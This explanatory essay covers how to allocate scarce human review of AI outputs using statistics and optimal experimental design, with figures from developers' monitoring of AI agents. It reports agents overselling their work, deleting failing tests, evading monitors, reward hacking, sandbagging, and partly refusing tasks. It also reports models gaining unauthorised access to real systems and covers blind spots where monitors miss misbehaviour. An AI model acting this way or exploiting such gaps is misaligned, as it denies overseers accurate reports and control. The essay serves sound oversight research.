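# Allocating scarce human oversight of AI outputs with optimal experimental design

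## The review problem and the ideas needed to state it

Human oversight of AI outputs means that people check what AI systems write and do. AI systems now produce far more than people can read, so whoever runs the check must choose which outputs people review. Methods for making this choice come from optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics about choosing which observations to make when only a limited number can be made, and from survey sampling, decision theory and game theory.

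The problem starts with a large set of cases. A case is one unit that a person could review, such as a model's answer, the transcript of an agent's work, or a red-team conversation, in which a tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Every case has a score, which is a cheap automatic rating, usually from another AI model, that estimates how likely the case is to be bad. A review is one human check of one case, and the label is the resulting verdict. The review budget is the number of reviews, or hours of review, available in a period. A selection rule decides which cases people review, and a case's selection probability is the chance that the rule picks it.

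At the largest developers, cases far outnumber reviews. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' disclosures, including figures from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Automatic monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, those 50 come from roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts. OpenAI's disclosures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs were escalated for review.

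Scores, by comparison, take very few resources to produce. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each of its own conversations straight after responding. The system adds a short instruction, and the model returns a brief assessment: whether the request looks harmful, the kind of harm involved, its priority for human review, whether the model refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation.

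### Oversight per hour of human time

When AIs take many actions, a person who spent long enough on any single action might eventually understand it, but nobody has time to do this for every action. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, considers this situation more central than one in which actions are too subtle for any human to understand, which is where much writing on scalable oversight (techniques for judging an AI's actions that still work when the AI is very capable) starts. When time is the constraint, oversight techniques are mainly a way to get better judgements for each hour of human time.

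Shlegeris argues that a developer has many actions to oversee, so it must decide how much human labour to give each one. That amount will be far less than the whole project's budget, and it determines how subtle a bad action can be before reviewers miss it. He also expects much of the risk from AI to come from early, powerful models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would escape notice if the developer spent its entire budget examining it, but very plausible that the action would escape the scrutiny it would get in practice.

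The discussion under the post gives an example in which an agent adds a feature to a code base, runs some tests in an isolated environment and submits the change. A reviewer must rate the change and decide whether it plants a vulnerability, which may require reading parts of the code base, the tests and the full record of the agent's work. The reviewer needs to know how good the submitted solution is, but not what the best possible solution would be. An engineer can do this review, but it takes a long time.

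Shlegeris makes an exception for arbitrarily subtle actions. Checking one would cost more than the project's whole budget, so the check is impossible in practice. A selection rule can send such an action to a reviewer, but the reviewer's label will be of little use.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives one measure of how much extra human time improves labels. Its 475 participants, who were recruited online and not screened for fact-checking skill, judged whether sentences from AI answers were accurate. On average, they agreed with a high-quality reference label 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority view of about five and a half ratings per sentence raised agreement to 80.6%. Participants made about 25 ratings an hour, so this gain of 5.5 percentage points required about thirteen minutes of human time per sentence, compared with a little over two for a single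 rating.

An AI rater with a search engine did better than either, at 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences (out of 1,918) where the AI rater was least confident, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Human review therefore improved accuracy considerably on some cases and would have reduced it on others by replacing a better AI verdict. This result comes from one task and from raters without special training, and experts reading agent transcripts may compare differently with an AI rater.

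Shlegeris distinguishes low throughput, where the budget yields too few labels, from high latency, where the labels arrive too late. A shortage of reviewers can turn low throughput into high latency. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident set off 5,000 flags and staff could read 50 a week, the backlog would take nearly two years to clear.

### A week of 100,000 transcripts

We can compare selection rules using a worked example. Suppose that a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts in a week and that its staff can review 500 of them, or one in 200. The company sorts the transcripts by score into three strata, which are groups that are sampled separately.

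| Stratum | Cases | Share that is bad | Bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Middle score | 9,000 | 2% | 180 |
| Low score | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.47% | 470 |

The failure rate, meaning the share of all cases that are bad whether or not anyone reviews them, is 0.47%. The reviewer does not know this figure or any other in the last two columns, but sees the scores and the number of cases in each stratum and has to work out the rest from 500 labels. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes the same difficulty in business research, where firms have plenty of cheap AI signals and few human labels. It assumes that the AI's reliability differs from task to task and that the firm cannot know it in advance.

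The score in the example predicts bad cases well, since a high-score case is 200 times as likely to be bad as a low-score case. But 270 of the 470 bad cases lie outside the high-score stratum, because the other two strata are much larger.

The example assumes that every label is correct, which the results of Jain and colleagues show to be optimistic, and that all bad cases are equally important. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a case's priority should depend on its impact, the cost of reviewing it and whether anyone can still intervene, as well as how likely it is to be wrong.

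### Errors, beliefs and uncertainty

A score can err in two ways. Suppose the company flags every case in the high-score stratum and no others. The false positive rate, the share of good cases it flags, is 800 of 99,530, or 0.8%. The false negative rate, the share of bad cases it fails to flag, is 270 of 470, or 57%. Despite the low false positive rate, four out of five flags are false alarms, because good cases outnumber bad ones by more than 200 to one.

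Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessments that caught 78% of the conversations flagged by a stronger classifier, with a false positive rate of 1%. That classifier was also an AI system, so the error rates could differ when measured against careful human verdicts. If the same rates held in the example, the score would still flag about 367 bad transcripts and about 995 good ones, well over twice as many as the staff can read.

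The false negative rate is the harder of the two to measure, because it requires knowing about bad cases that the score missed. Companies therefore plant synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions, and count how many the monitors flag. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports the share of these transcripts that the monitors flag, but not the share that passes the later filters and reaches a person.

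Reviews change what the reviewer believes. A prior probability is a degree of belief before seeing some piece of evidence, and a posterior probability is the degree of belief after seeing it. Suppose the reviewer thinks the share of bad cases in the low-score stratum is either 0.1% or 1%, and gives each possibility a prior of 50%. The reviewer then checks 100 low-score cases and finds that all are good. This result has a probability of about 0.905 if the share is 0.1% and about 0.366 if it is 1%. Under Bayes' rule, each possibility's posterior is proportional to its prior times the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true. The equal priors cancel, so the 100 good cases raise the probability of the lower share only from 50% to 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.366), or 71%.

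Entropy puts a number on how uncertain a belief is, in units called bits. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability *p*, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and zero when one is certain. In the example just given, the reviewer started at 1 bit and ended at about 0.87 bits, with a belief of 71% to 29%. The 100 reviews removed 0.13 bits of uncertainty about the low-score stratum.

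Variance measures how widely a quantity scatters, as the average squared distance from its mean. If a bad label counts as 1 and a good label as 0, and a share *p* of the cases is bad, the variance of a single label is p(1 − p). That gives 0.16 in the high-score stratum and about 0.001 in the low-score stratum, where nearly every label is the same. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 0.4 and about 0.03. The average of *n* independent labels has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so halving the standard deviation of an estimate takes four times as many reviews.

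### Four purposes of a review

People review AI outputs to measure the failure rate, catch bad cases, learn what kinds of failure exist, and deter misbehaviour. Each purpose requires a different sample of cases.

Measuring the failure rate requires a sample that represents all 100,000 transcripts, including the low-score ones that nobody suspects. The simplest method is to draw 500 at random with equal chances. Such a sample contains between two and three bad cases on average, and about one sample in ten contains none. The resulting estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is 0.31 percentage points, which is large compared with the true rate of 0.47%.

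This is a poor way to catch bad cases. If the staff do all 500 reviews in the high-score stratum, they can expect to find about 100 bad cases. But those labels can't be used directly to measure the failure rate, because one in five of the reviewed cases is bad, more than forty times the rate for the whole week. The reviews also give no information about the 270 bad cases in the other strata.

To learn what kinds of failure exist, staff need to review a varied sample. Suppose that most of the bad high-score transcripts show agents deleting a test that their code failed. Staff will learn about this habit from the first few reviews and learn little more from the next ninety. A kind of failure that the scoring model does not detect will probably have a low score, so the sample must include transcripts unlike those already reviewed. Developers' automatic tools partly address this need. On its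 Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a monitor that uses a written list of potential harms but is also instructed to flag plainly harmful use outside the list. A companion system, Clio, clusters interactions so that staff can see broad patterns of use.

Review can deter misbehaviour only if whoever might misbehave faces some chance of review when they act. This applies both to people who misuse a model and to strategic models, whose behaviour depends on which outputs they expect people to review. If the staff read only high-score cases, anyone who can keep a transcript's score low runs no risk. A sample meant to deter must therefore be hard to predict and give every group of cases some chance of selection. Drawing 500 of 100,000 transcripts with equal chances gives each one a 0.5% probability of selection. Whether that deters anyone depends on what they stand to gain from misbehaving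 and what happens to them when a reviewer notices.

### Five answers

Most companies want several of these things from the same 500 reviews. Researchers and developers have proposed five main ways of choosing the cases, which differ in the purpose they put first:

- Rank the cases by score and review those that look worst, working down the list until the budget runs out.
- Review the cases whose labels should teach the most, as measured by expected information gain (EIG), the average reduction in entropy that a label would bring.
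- Review the cases whose labels could change a decision, such as whether to release a model, as measured by the value of information (VOI).
- Draw a random sample in which the scores shape each case's selection probability, and use those known probabilities to estimate the failure rate across all cases.
- Set the selection probabilities as an inspector would against an opponent who knows the rule and will misbehave wherever review is least likely to hurt.

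## Reviewing the cases that look worst, as developers do now

Developers mostly follow the first of these rules. An automatic monitor scores the cases, and people read the ones with the highest scores. They do this because, if every review takes the same time, it maximizes the number of bad cases they can expect to find. That number is the sum of each reviewed case's probability of being bad, and no set of 500 cases has a larger sum than the 500 most likely to be bad. The scores don't need to be accurate probabilities as long as they rank the cases correctly.

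In the example of 100,000 transcripts, the advantage over a random sample lasts only until the high-score stratum runs out. Reviewers find about 100 bad cases in the first 500 transcripts from that stratum and would find the other 100 in the next 500. The 500 after that would come from the middle stratum, where they would find about ten.

Reading time can also change how the strata rank. If a high-score transcript took an hour to read and a middle-score one took five minutes, staff would find 0.2 bad cases an hour in the high-score stratum and 0.24 in the middle one.

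### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. An AI monitor reads the record of each run, including the agent's written reasoning, and grades any misbehaviour by severity, and people review the more severe cases. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system monitored tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

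OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, close to the about 50 transcripts that Anthropic's staff read each week. But many of the alerts came from OpenAI's red-teamers, who were provoking the agents on purpose, so the total overstates how often ordinary work set off an alert.

OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with employees' internal reports. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported, as well as some they had not. This test is fairly easy to pass, because employees report the misbehaviour they notice, which is probably also easier for a monitor to detect.

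Reading the worst cases first also allows a fast response. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, cites an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. A weekly random sample of one run in 200 would almost certainly have missed that run, and even if the sample had included it, the review would have come late.

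A monitor can only rank the cases it receives. In March, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside check of how much agent activity the system monitored up to 21 July, carried out by one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The resulting estimate of coverage was roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

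The two figures may not conflict, since agents also do work other than coding and OpenAI was expanding the system at the time. But if coverage was at the low end of METR's range, a quarter of the traffic had no score, so reviewers could not have found it by ranking outputs by score.

### Monitoring as evidence in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses monitoring in an argument about how dangerous the company's models are. The part on misalignment rests on eight claims. In the fifth, where monitoring matters most, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" if it comes from misalignment that the company already knows about or that appears only in narrow circumstances. An appendix describes the automated monitoring of transcripts after the event, tests of that monitoring, and controls that block actions.

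According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, part of the reasoning is that a model would have to think about its plan a great deal to succeed even once, so Anthropic would catch it at least once. This depends on how likely the monitor is to catch each attempt and whether the attempts are independent. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability *t*, independently of the others, the chance that *k* attempts all escape is (1 − t)ᵏ. When *t* is 50%, five attempts all escape about 3% of the time. When *t* is 5%, even 20 attempts all escape 36% of the time. If the attempts share a feature that the monitor cannot detect, they are not independent, and all of them may escape.

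Similarly, OpenAI's five months without an alert at the highest level are good evidence that few such cases occurred, but only if the monitor would have caught a fair share of them.

thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice, and points to a case in which it did not. During cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review, which events at OpenAI had prompted.

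Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. To save time, it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff came across the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

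Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others as severe. People could not have done this review, which would take about 3,500 years at 50 transcripts a week. The search could still have missed incidents, because Claude saw only the transcripts that the first scan flagged and may have misjudged some of those.

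ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the incidents fell in a part of Anthropic's agent use where monitoring sampled only 0.2% of activity. If each incident took up one transcript, that gave each a chance of one in 500 of being in the sample, and all four would have escaped it more than 99% of the time. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring after the event to most other forms of internal agent use, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

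Flags can also fail to reach reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure from the risk report. About 50,000 contractors held around 133 million exchanges with Claude between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking of dangerous exchanges and the logging of flags, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". When no flags arrive, the people who read them can't tell whether the system has failed or nothing has gone wrong.

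Similar problems can arise on a small scale. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that some agents at Anthropic partly refused their work, and that nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. An essay on yage.ai, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), relates the episode to a wider change in how people check long tasks, in which they look at progress scores, passing tests and model-written summaries and seldom watch the work itself.

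Outside reviewers have had little opportunity to test evidence of this kind. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report, so the reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its account of the monitoring but could not check that account against transcripts. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

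An earlier pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had a wider scope. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them very hard to shut down. Each company could leave the pilot unannounced before it approved the use of its information, so a company with embarrassing monitoring results could have kept them out of the report.

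The terms for outside evaluators improved in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. METR set out its approach to risk assessment on 14 October and applied it in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Employee-like access could also let an evaluator choose which transcripts to read, instead of relying on those the developer's monitors had picked out.

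### AI auditors and false alarms

Evaluators with that much access, like developers, have more transcripts than they can read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. To investigate, METR had to read about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). METR gave most of the reading to AI agents of its own and spent roughly $400,000 on them.

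METR's investigators called the AI agents they used to read transcripts "often-unreliable" and warned that these agents might have made errors nobody caught. They found that one reader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They thought the readers' biases had probably influenced their own impressions, and they had no protection against a reader that tried to deceive them.

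These caveats are more serious than those for a monitor that only ranks cases. A ranking error makes a person read the wrong transcript, but when an AI also summarises the transcripts, its errors can go straight into the person's conclusions.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that other scientists can judge the conclusions. Cotra worked on the Hugging Face report and acknowledges that it included an appendix on methods but not the prompts given to the AI readers. This is a considerable gap because the prompts determined what the readers looked for.

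Hall and Thompson tested how well AI auditors tell good transcripts from bad. They used MALT, a METR dataset of transcripts of AI agents working on test tasks, which people had labelled for misbehaviour. The misbehaviour included reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a good result, and sandbagging, where it hides what it can do. The auditors were two models from METR's original study and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task.

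At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure may not hold in real cases. Most of the examples came from models that researchers had told to sabotage a task and whose reasoning they had then edited to remove those instructions. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces.

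A false positive rate of 5% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare bad cases are. If *r* is the failure rate, *t* the share of bad cases that the monitor catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

share of flags that are bad = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f).

Suppose that a monitor in the running example catches 98% of bad cases and has a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 461 of the 470 bad transcripts. It also flags 5% of the 99,530 good ones, which is 4,977. The total is about 5,400 flags, of which about 8.5% are bad. The same monitor does far better or worse at other failure rates:

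| Failure rate | Bad cases flagged | Good cases flagged | Share of flags that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 5% | 4,900 | 4,750 | 51% |
| 0.47% | 461 | 4,977 | 8.5% |
| 0.05% | 49 | 4,998 | 1% |

A test set with plenty of bad transcripts therefore gives a flattering impression of what reviewers will see in real use.

Staff with time for 500 reviews a week would need almost eleven weeks to read one week's flags. If they read 500 of them at random, they would find about 42 bad cases, fewer than half of the 100 they would find in the high-score stratum. Developers should therefore keep the monitor's full ranking and not reduce it to a yes or no. For half the flags to be bad, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.5% while the monitor still caught the same share of bad cases.

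Hall and Thompson similarly found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is.

The second half of that conclusion holds only if the company knows the auditor's error rates precisely. If a share *q* of all cases is flagged, the failure rate is (q − f) / (t − f). In the example, *q* is 5.44%, and the formula gives the correct rate of 0.47%. If the true false positive rate is 5.5% but the company still believes it is 5%, the flagged share rises to 5.9% and the formula gives a failure rate of 1.0%, more than double the true rate. When failures are this rare, a small error in the assumed false positive rate can be as large as the failure rate itself. The estimate is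 much more reliable when misbehaviour is common.

### Measuring misbehaviour in 8,600 coding sessions

Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for analysing AI agents, used an AI judge to estimate how often agents misbehave in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) reports the results for 8,600 coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

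The team began by reading individual sessions and chose two behaviours to measure. One was overselling, in which an agent gives a misleadingly good account of its work. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it could not convert. The other was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens the monitoring or review of its work without the user's permission.

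For each behaviour, the team gave Claude Fable an informal description, some annotated transcripts and examples of good rubrics for other behaviours. Claude turned these into a detailed rubric, which the team checked and partly rewrote by hand. The rubric contained a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples from sessions that people had spot-checked. An AI judge then applied it to every transcript and recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether the decision was close and whether the case was severe. A case counted as severe if it was both blatant and persistent, or if it had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into a live product.

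In the public data, the judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%.

Given sampling error, the true figure behind the 1.9% could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 2.3%. Mistakes by the judge could matter more. If it wrongly flagged one good session in every hundred, about half of its severe cases would be false. The team designed the procedure to avoid false positives among severe cases, and the judge flagged only a handful of the roughly 3,600 sessions from Transluce itself, which suggests that it doesn't often flag good work. But a judge designed to avoid false positives will miss some bad cases, so the true rates in the public data could be higher.

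The gap between the two sets of sessions also shows that a failure rate is specific to a particular group of users and tasks. Agents misbehave in 2% of SWE-chat sessions, but a company could not assume the same rate for its own agents. Zhang similarly warns against comparing the models in the study, since each worked on a different, non-random part of the data.

### How red-teamers choose their cases

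Red-team cases reach reviewers differently, because testers have to choose what to ask a model before there is any output to score. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated.

The way organisers of human exercises assign the work partly determines which cases testers examine. Some organisers ask for any harmful behaviour, while others name a single area, such as medicine or cybersecurity. The testers range from members of the public to licensed professionals and security specialists, and they may have half an hour or two weeks. Within those limits, they decide what to try. An expert will probably recognise dangerous answers in their field that a member of the public would think harmless, so the choice of testers affects the labels as well as the cases.

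Automated methods often choose inputs by search. One model writes attempts to elicit harmful replies, another scores each reply for harmfulness, and the scores guide the next round of attempts. This applies the rule of looking at the worst cases to inputs, and it can find harmful replies quickly. However, the search may keep returning to the first kind of failure it finds, because the score doesn't reward finding new kinds.

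The wording of the instructions also affects what testers find. Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real human exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacking model wrote 100 attempts from each version, and the team ran each one against five target models, for 22,500 attempts in all.

Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the harm either very broadly or very precisely, and when the instructions were short or long rather than medium in length. Success was also more common when the instructions included examples, but less common when they defined the harm explicitly. The same patterns appeared when a frontier model was both attacker and target. AI models did all the attacking and judging, so human testers might respond differently to the same wording.

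Feffer and colleagues conclude that the organisers of a red-teaming exercise decide which risks it covers, because the instructions limit which harms can come up. They want organisers to publish the instructions with the results. Without the instructions, a reader who learns that testers found no failures of some kind cannot tell whether they looked for any. Readers also can't use a red-teaming success rate to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the testers were trying to make it fail.

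### The cases nobody reads

Reviews confined to the high-score stratum give no information about the other 99,000 transcripts. If 1% of the transcripts in the low-score stratum were bad instead of 0.1%, that stratum would contain 900 bad cases instead of 90, and the week's total would be 1,280 instead of 470. The staff would still read the same 500 transcripts, find the same 100 or so bad ones and have no reason to think anything was different.

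Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. If the number of bad cases the staff find falls to 50 the following month, the agents may be behaving better, or they may be misbehaving in ways that the monitor scores low. A model that deliberately avoids flags would produce the same fall.

The gap can also perpetuate itself. Developers can use reviewers' labels to improve a monitor, but if reviewers label only cases that the monitor scored high, the labels can correct its false alarms and not its misses. In the example, the labels would help correct the scores of the 80% of high-score cases that were good, while the 270 bad cases in the other strata would keep getting low scores.

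Developers also learn about low-score cases from employees, who report misbehaviour they come across, and from planted transcripts, which test whether a monitor catches the kinds of misbehaviour its designers thought of. Neither source measures how often other misbehaviour occurs in these cases, so some researchers would use part of the review budget to read a random sample. Even then, the rarest failures may not appear in any sample small enough for people to read.

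## Reviewing where a label is expected to teach most

A company can rank cases for review by how much it expects to learn from each label, rather than by how bad each case is likely to be. Transcripts that are almost certainly bad or almost certainly good then rank low, because their labels are easy to predict.

This approach comes from Bayesian experimental design. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) traces the wider field to agricultural trials of the early twentieth century, when a good design made a hypothesis test sensitive. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by the information it would provide about an unknown quantity. Such calculations were mostly infeasible fifty years ago, but faster computers and better algorithms have since made them practical.

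### Calculating expected information gain

Let θ (theta) stand for the unknown, such as the share of bad cases in a stratum, and let *y* stand for the label that a review would yield. H(θ) is the entropy of the current belief about θ. H(θ | y) is the entropy that will remain after the label, averaged over the possible labels according to how likely each one is. Expected information gain is the difference:

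EIG = H(θ) − H(θ | y).

Using this formula directly means working out a new posterior for every label the reviewer might give. There is an easier form. The entropy of θ and *y* together is the same whichever of them we learn first:

H(θ, y) = H(y) + H(θ | y) = H(θ) + H(y | θ).

Rearranging this gives

EIG = H(θ) − H(θ | y) = H(y) − H(y | θ).

Both expressions equal the mutual information between θ and *y*, which is the amount by which learning either one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the second expression, H(y) is the entropy of the predicted label, and H(y | θ) is the average entropy that would remain if the reviewer knew θ.

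Researchers use the second form in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people label. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because it picks the case where predictions from the plausible values of the unknown disagree most about the label. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that Lindley's EIG, BALD and the older query-by-committee method all use the same quantity.

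The subtraction removes cases that are merely noisy. Suppose a company's policy on some request is so vague that reviewers split evenly over it, whatever is true of the agents. The predicted label has 1 bit of entropy and would still have 1 bit if the company knew everything about its agents, so the EIG is zero.

Now suppose that some transcripts contain gaps, and the company thinks it equally likely that agents are deleting records or that the logging software is faulty. A reviewer who reads one of these transcripts closely would label it bad with probability 95% if agents are deleting records and 5% if the software is faulty. The predicted label again has an entropy of 1 bit, which falls to 0.29 bits once the explanation is known, so the EIG is 0.71 bits.

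A rule that sends people the cases with scores nearest 50% could not distinguish these two transcripts. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which uses BALD to choose galaxy images for labelling, describes the better rule as selecting for confident disagreement, where each possible model makes a confident prediction but the predictions differ.

### What one label is worth

We can calculate EIG exactly for a stratum's rate of bad cases. The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a common way to describe a belief about a rate. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, under which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. Each bad label adds one to *a* and each good label adds one to *b*, and the expected rate is a / (a + b).

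With a uniform prior, the next label is equally likely to be good or bad, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the reviewer knew the rate, the average entropy would be 0.721 bits. The EIG is the difference, 0.279 bits. The other formula gives the same answer. The uniform distribution has an entropy of zero on the scale used for continuous quantities, and either label changes the belief to one with an entropy of −0.279 bits. (Entropy can be negative on this scale, but only differences matter here.)

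| Belief about the rate | Equivalent evidence, starting from uniform | Expected rate | Entropy of next label | Average entropy if the rate were known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | None | 50% | 1.000 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 8 good | 10% | 0.469 | 0.408 | 0.061 |
| Beta(10, 90) | 9 bad, 89 good | 10% | 0.469 | 0.462 | 0.007 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 98 good | 1% | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.006 |

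A label's EIG depends mostly on how much the reviewer already knows about the stratum. The second and third beliefs have the same expected rate, but the EIG is almost nine times as high for the second, which is based on far less evidence. The last two beliefs have very different expected rates but are based on equal amounts of evidence, and their EIGs are nearly the same.

EIG is an average, and a surprising label can leave the reviewer less certain. Under Beta(1, 9), there is a 90% chance of a good label, which would lower the entropy by 0.136 bits, and a 10% chance of a bad one, which would raise it by 0.615 bits because higher rates would become plausible. On average, the entropy would fall by 0.061 bits.

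### The review loop and the choice of unknown

A company can apply the rule one review at a time:

1. Start with a prior for each stratum's rate.
2. Calculate the EIG of one more label from each stratum and draw a case from the stratum where it is highest.
3. Have a person review the case.
4. Update the belief about that stratum, then go back to the second step.

In the example of 100,000 transcripts, suppose the company starts with a uniform prior for each of its three strata. Every label from a stratum lowers the value of the next label from that stratum, so the rule keeps moving between strata. After 500 reviews, it will typically have selected about 150 to 180 cases from each.

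This split would be sensible if the company cared equally about the three rates, but it ignores that the low-score stratum has 90,000 cases and the high-score stratum only 1,000. If the company wants to know the failure rate across all cases, it should have treated that overall rate as the unknown.

The overall failure rate is the average of the three strata's failure rates, weighted by size. The high-score stratum contains 1% of the outputs, the middle one 9% and the low-score one 90%. Starting from uniform priors, a label from any stratum gives 0.279 bits of information about that stratum's own failure rate. A label from the low-score stratum reduces the variance of the belief about the overall rate by 33% on average, compared with 0.33% for the middle stratum and 0.004% for the high-score one.

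If the company wants to estimate the overall failure rate, the rule will therefore assign most of the 500 reviews to the low-score stratum. This lowers the standard deviation of the estimate to about 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.24 under an equal split. The improvement is modest because an equal split already gives the low-score stratum more than 150 reviews. With 20 small strata and one very large one, an equal split would do much worse.

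*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the same mistake. A system meant to learn someone's taste in films could ask for their favourite ice cream. It can't predict the answer, so it would learn a lot about their taste in ice cream, but the EIG about films is zero.

The rule also assigns value only to information about unknowns that the company has included in its model. If the model includes only a rate of bad cases for each stratum, a transcript showing an entirely new kind of failure counts no more than any other bad transcript. And EIG weights every bit of information about the chosen unknown equally, whether or not it could affect a decision.

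### D-optimal and A-optimal designs

Before EIG was practical to compute, statisticians mostly judged designs by the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data will determine a set of unknowns. Its inverse is approximately the covariance matrix of the estimates. The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are the variances of the estimates, and the other entries measure how the errors in different estimates vary together.

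To choose between designs, statisticians reduce this covariance matrix to one number. According to Huan and colleagues, the names for the different ways of doing this go back to Jack Kiefer in 1958. A D-optimal design minimises the matrix's determinant, and therefore the volume of the region where the unknowns plausibly lie. An A-optimal design minimises its trace, which is the sum of the variances, and therefore the average variance.

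Minimizing the determinant and minimizing the trace can lead to very different allocations of reviews. In the example, the estimates for the three strata are independent, so the determinant is the product of their variances. It is smallest when each stratum gets a third of the reviews, whatever the true rates are. The trace is smallest when the reviews are in proportion to the standard deviation of a label in each stratum, which means about 350 reviews in the high-score stratum, 122 in the middle one and 28 in the low-score one. To calculate this split, the company would need to know the rates roughly, but at first it could only guess them.

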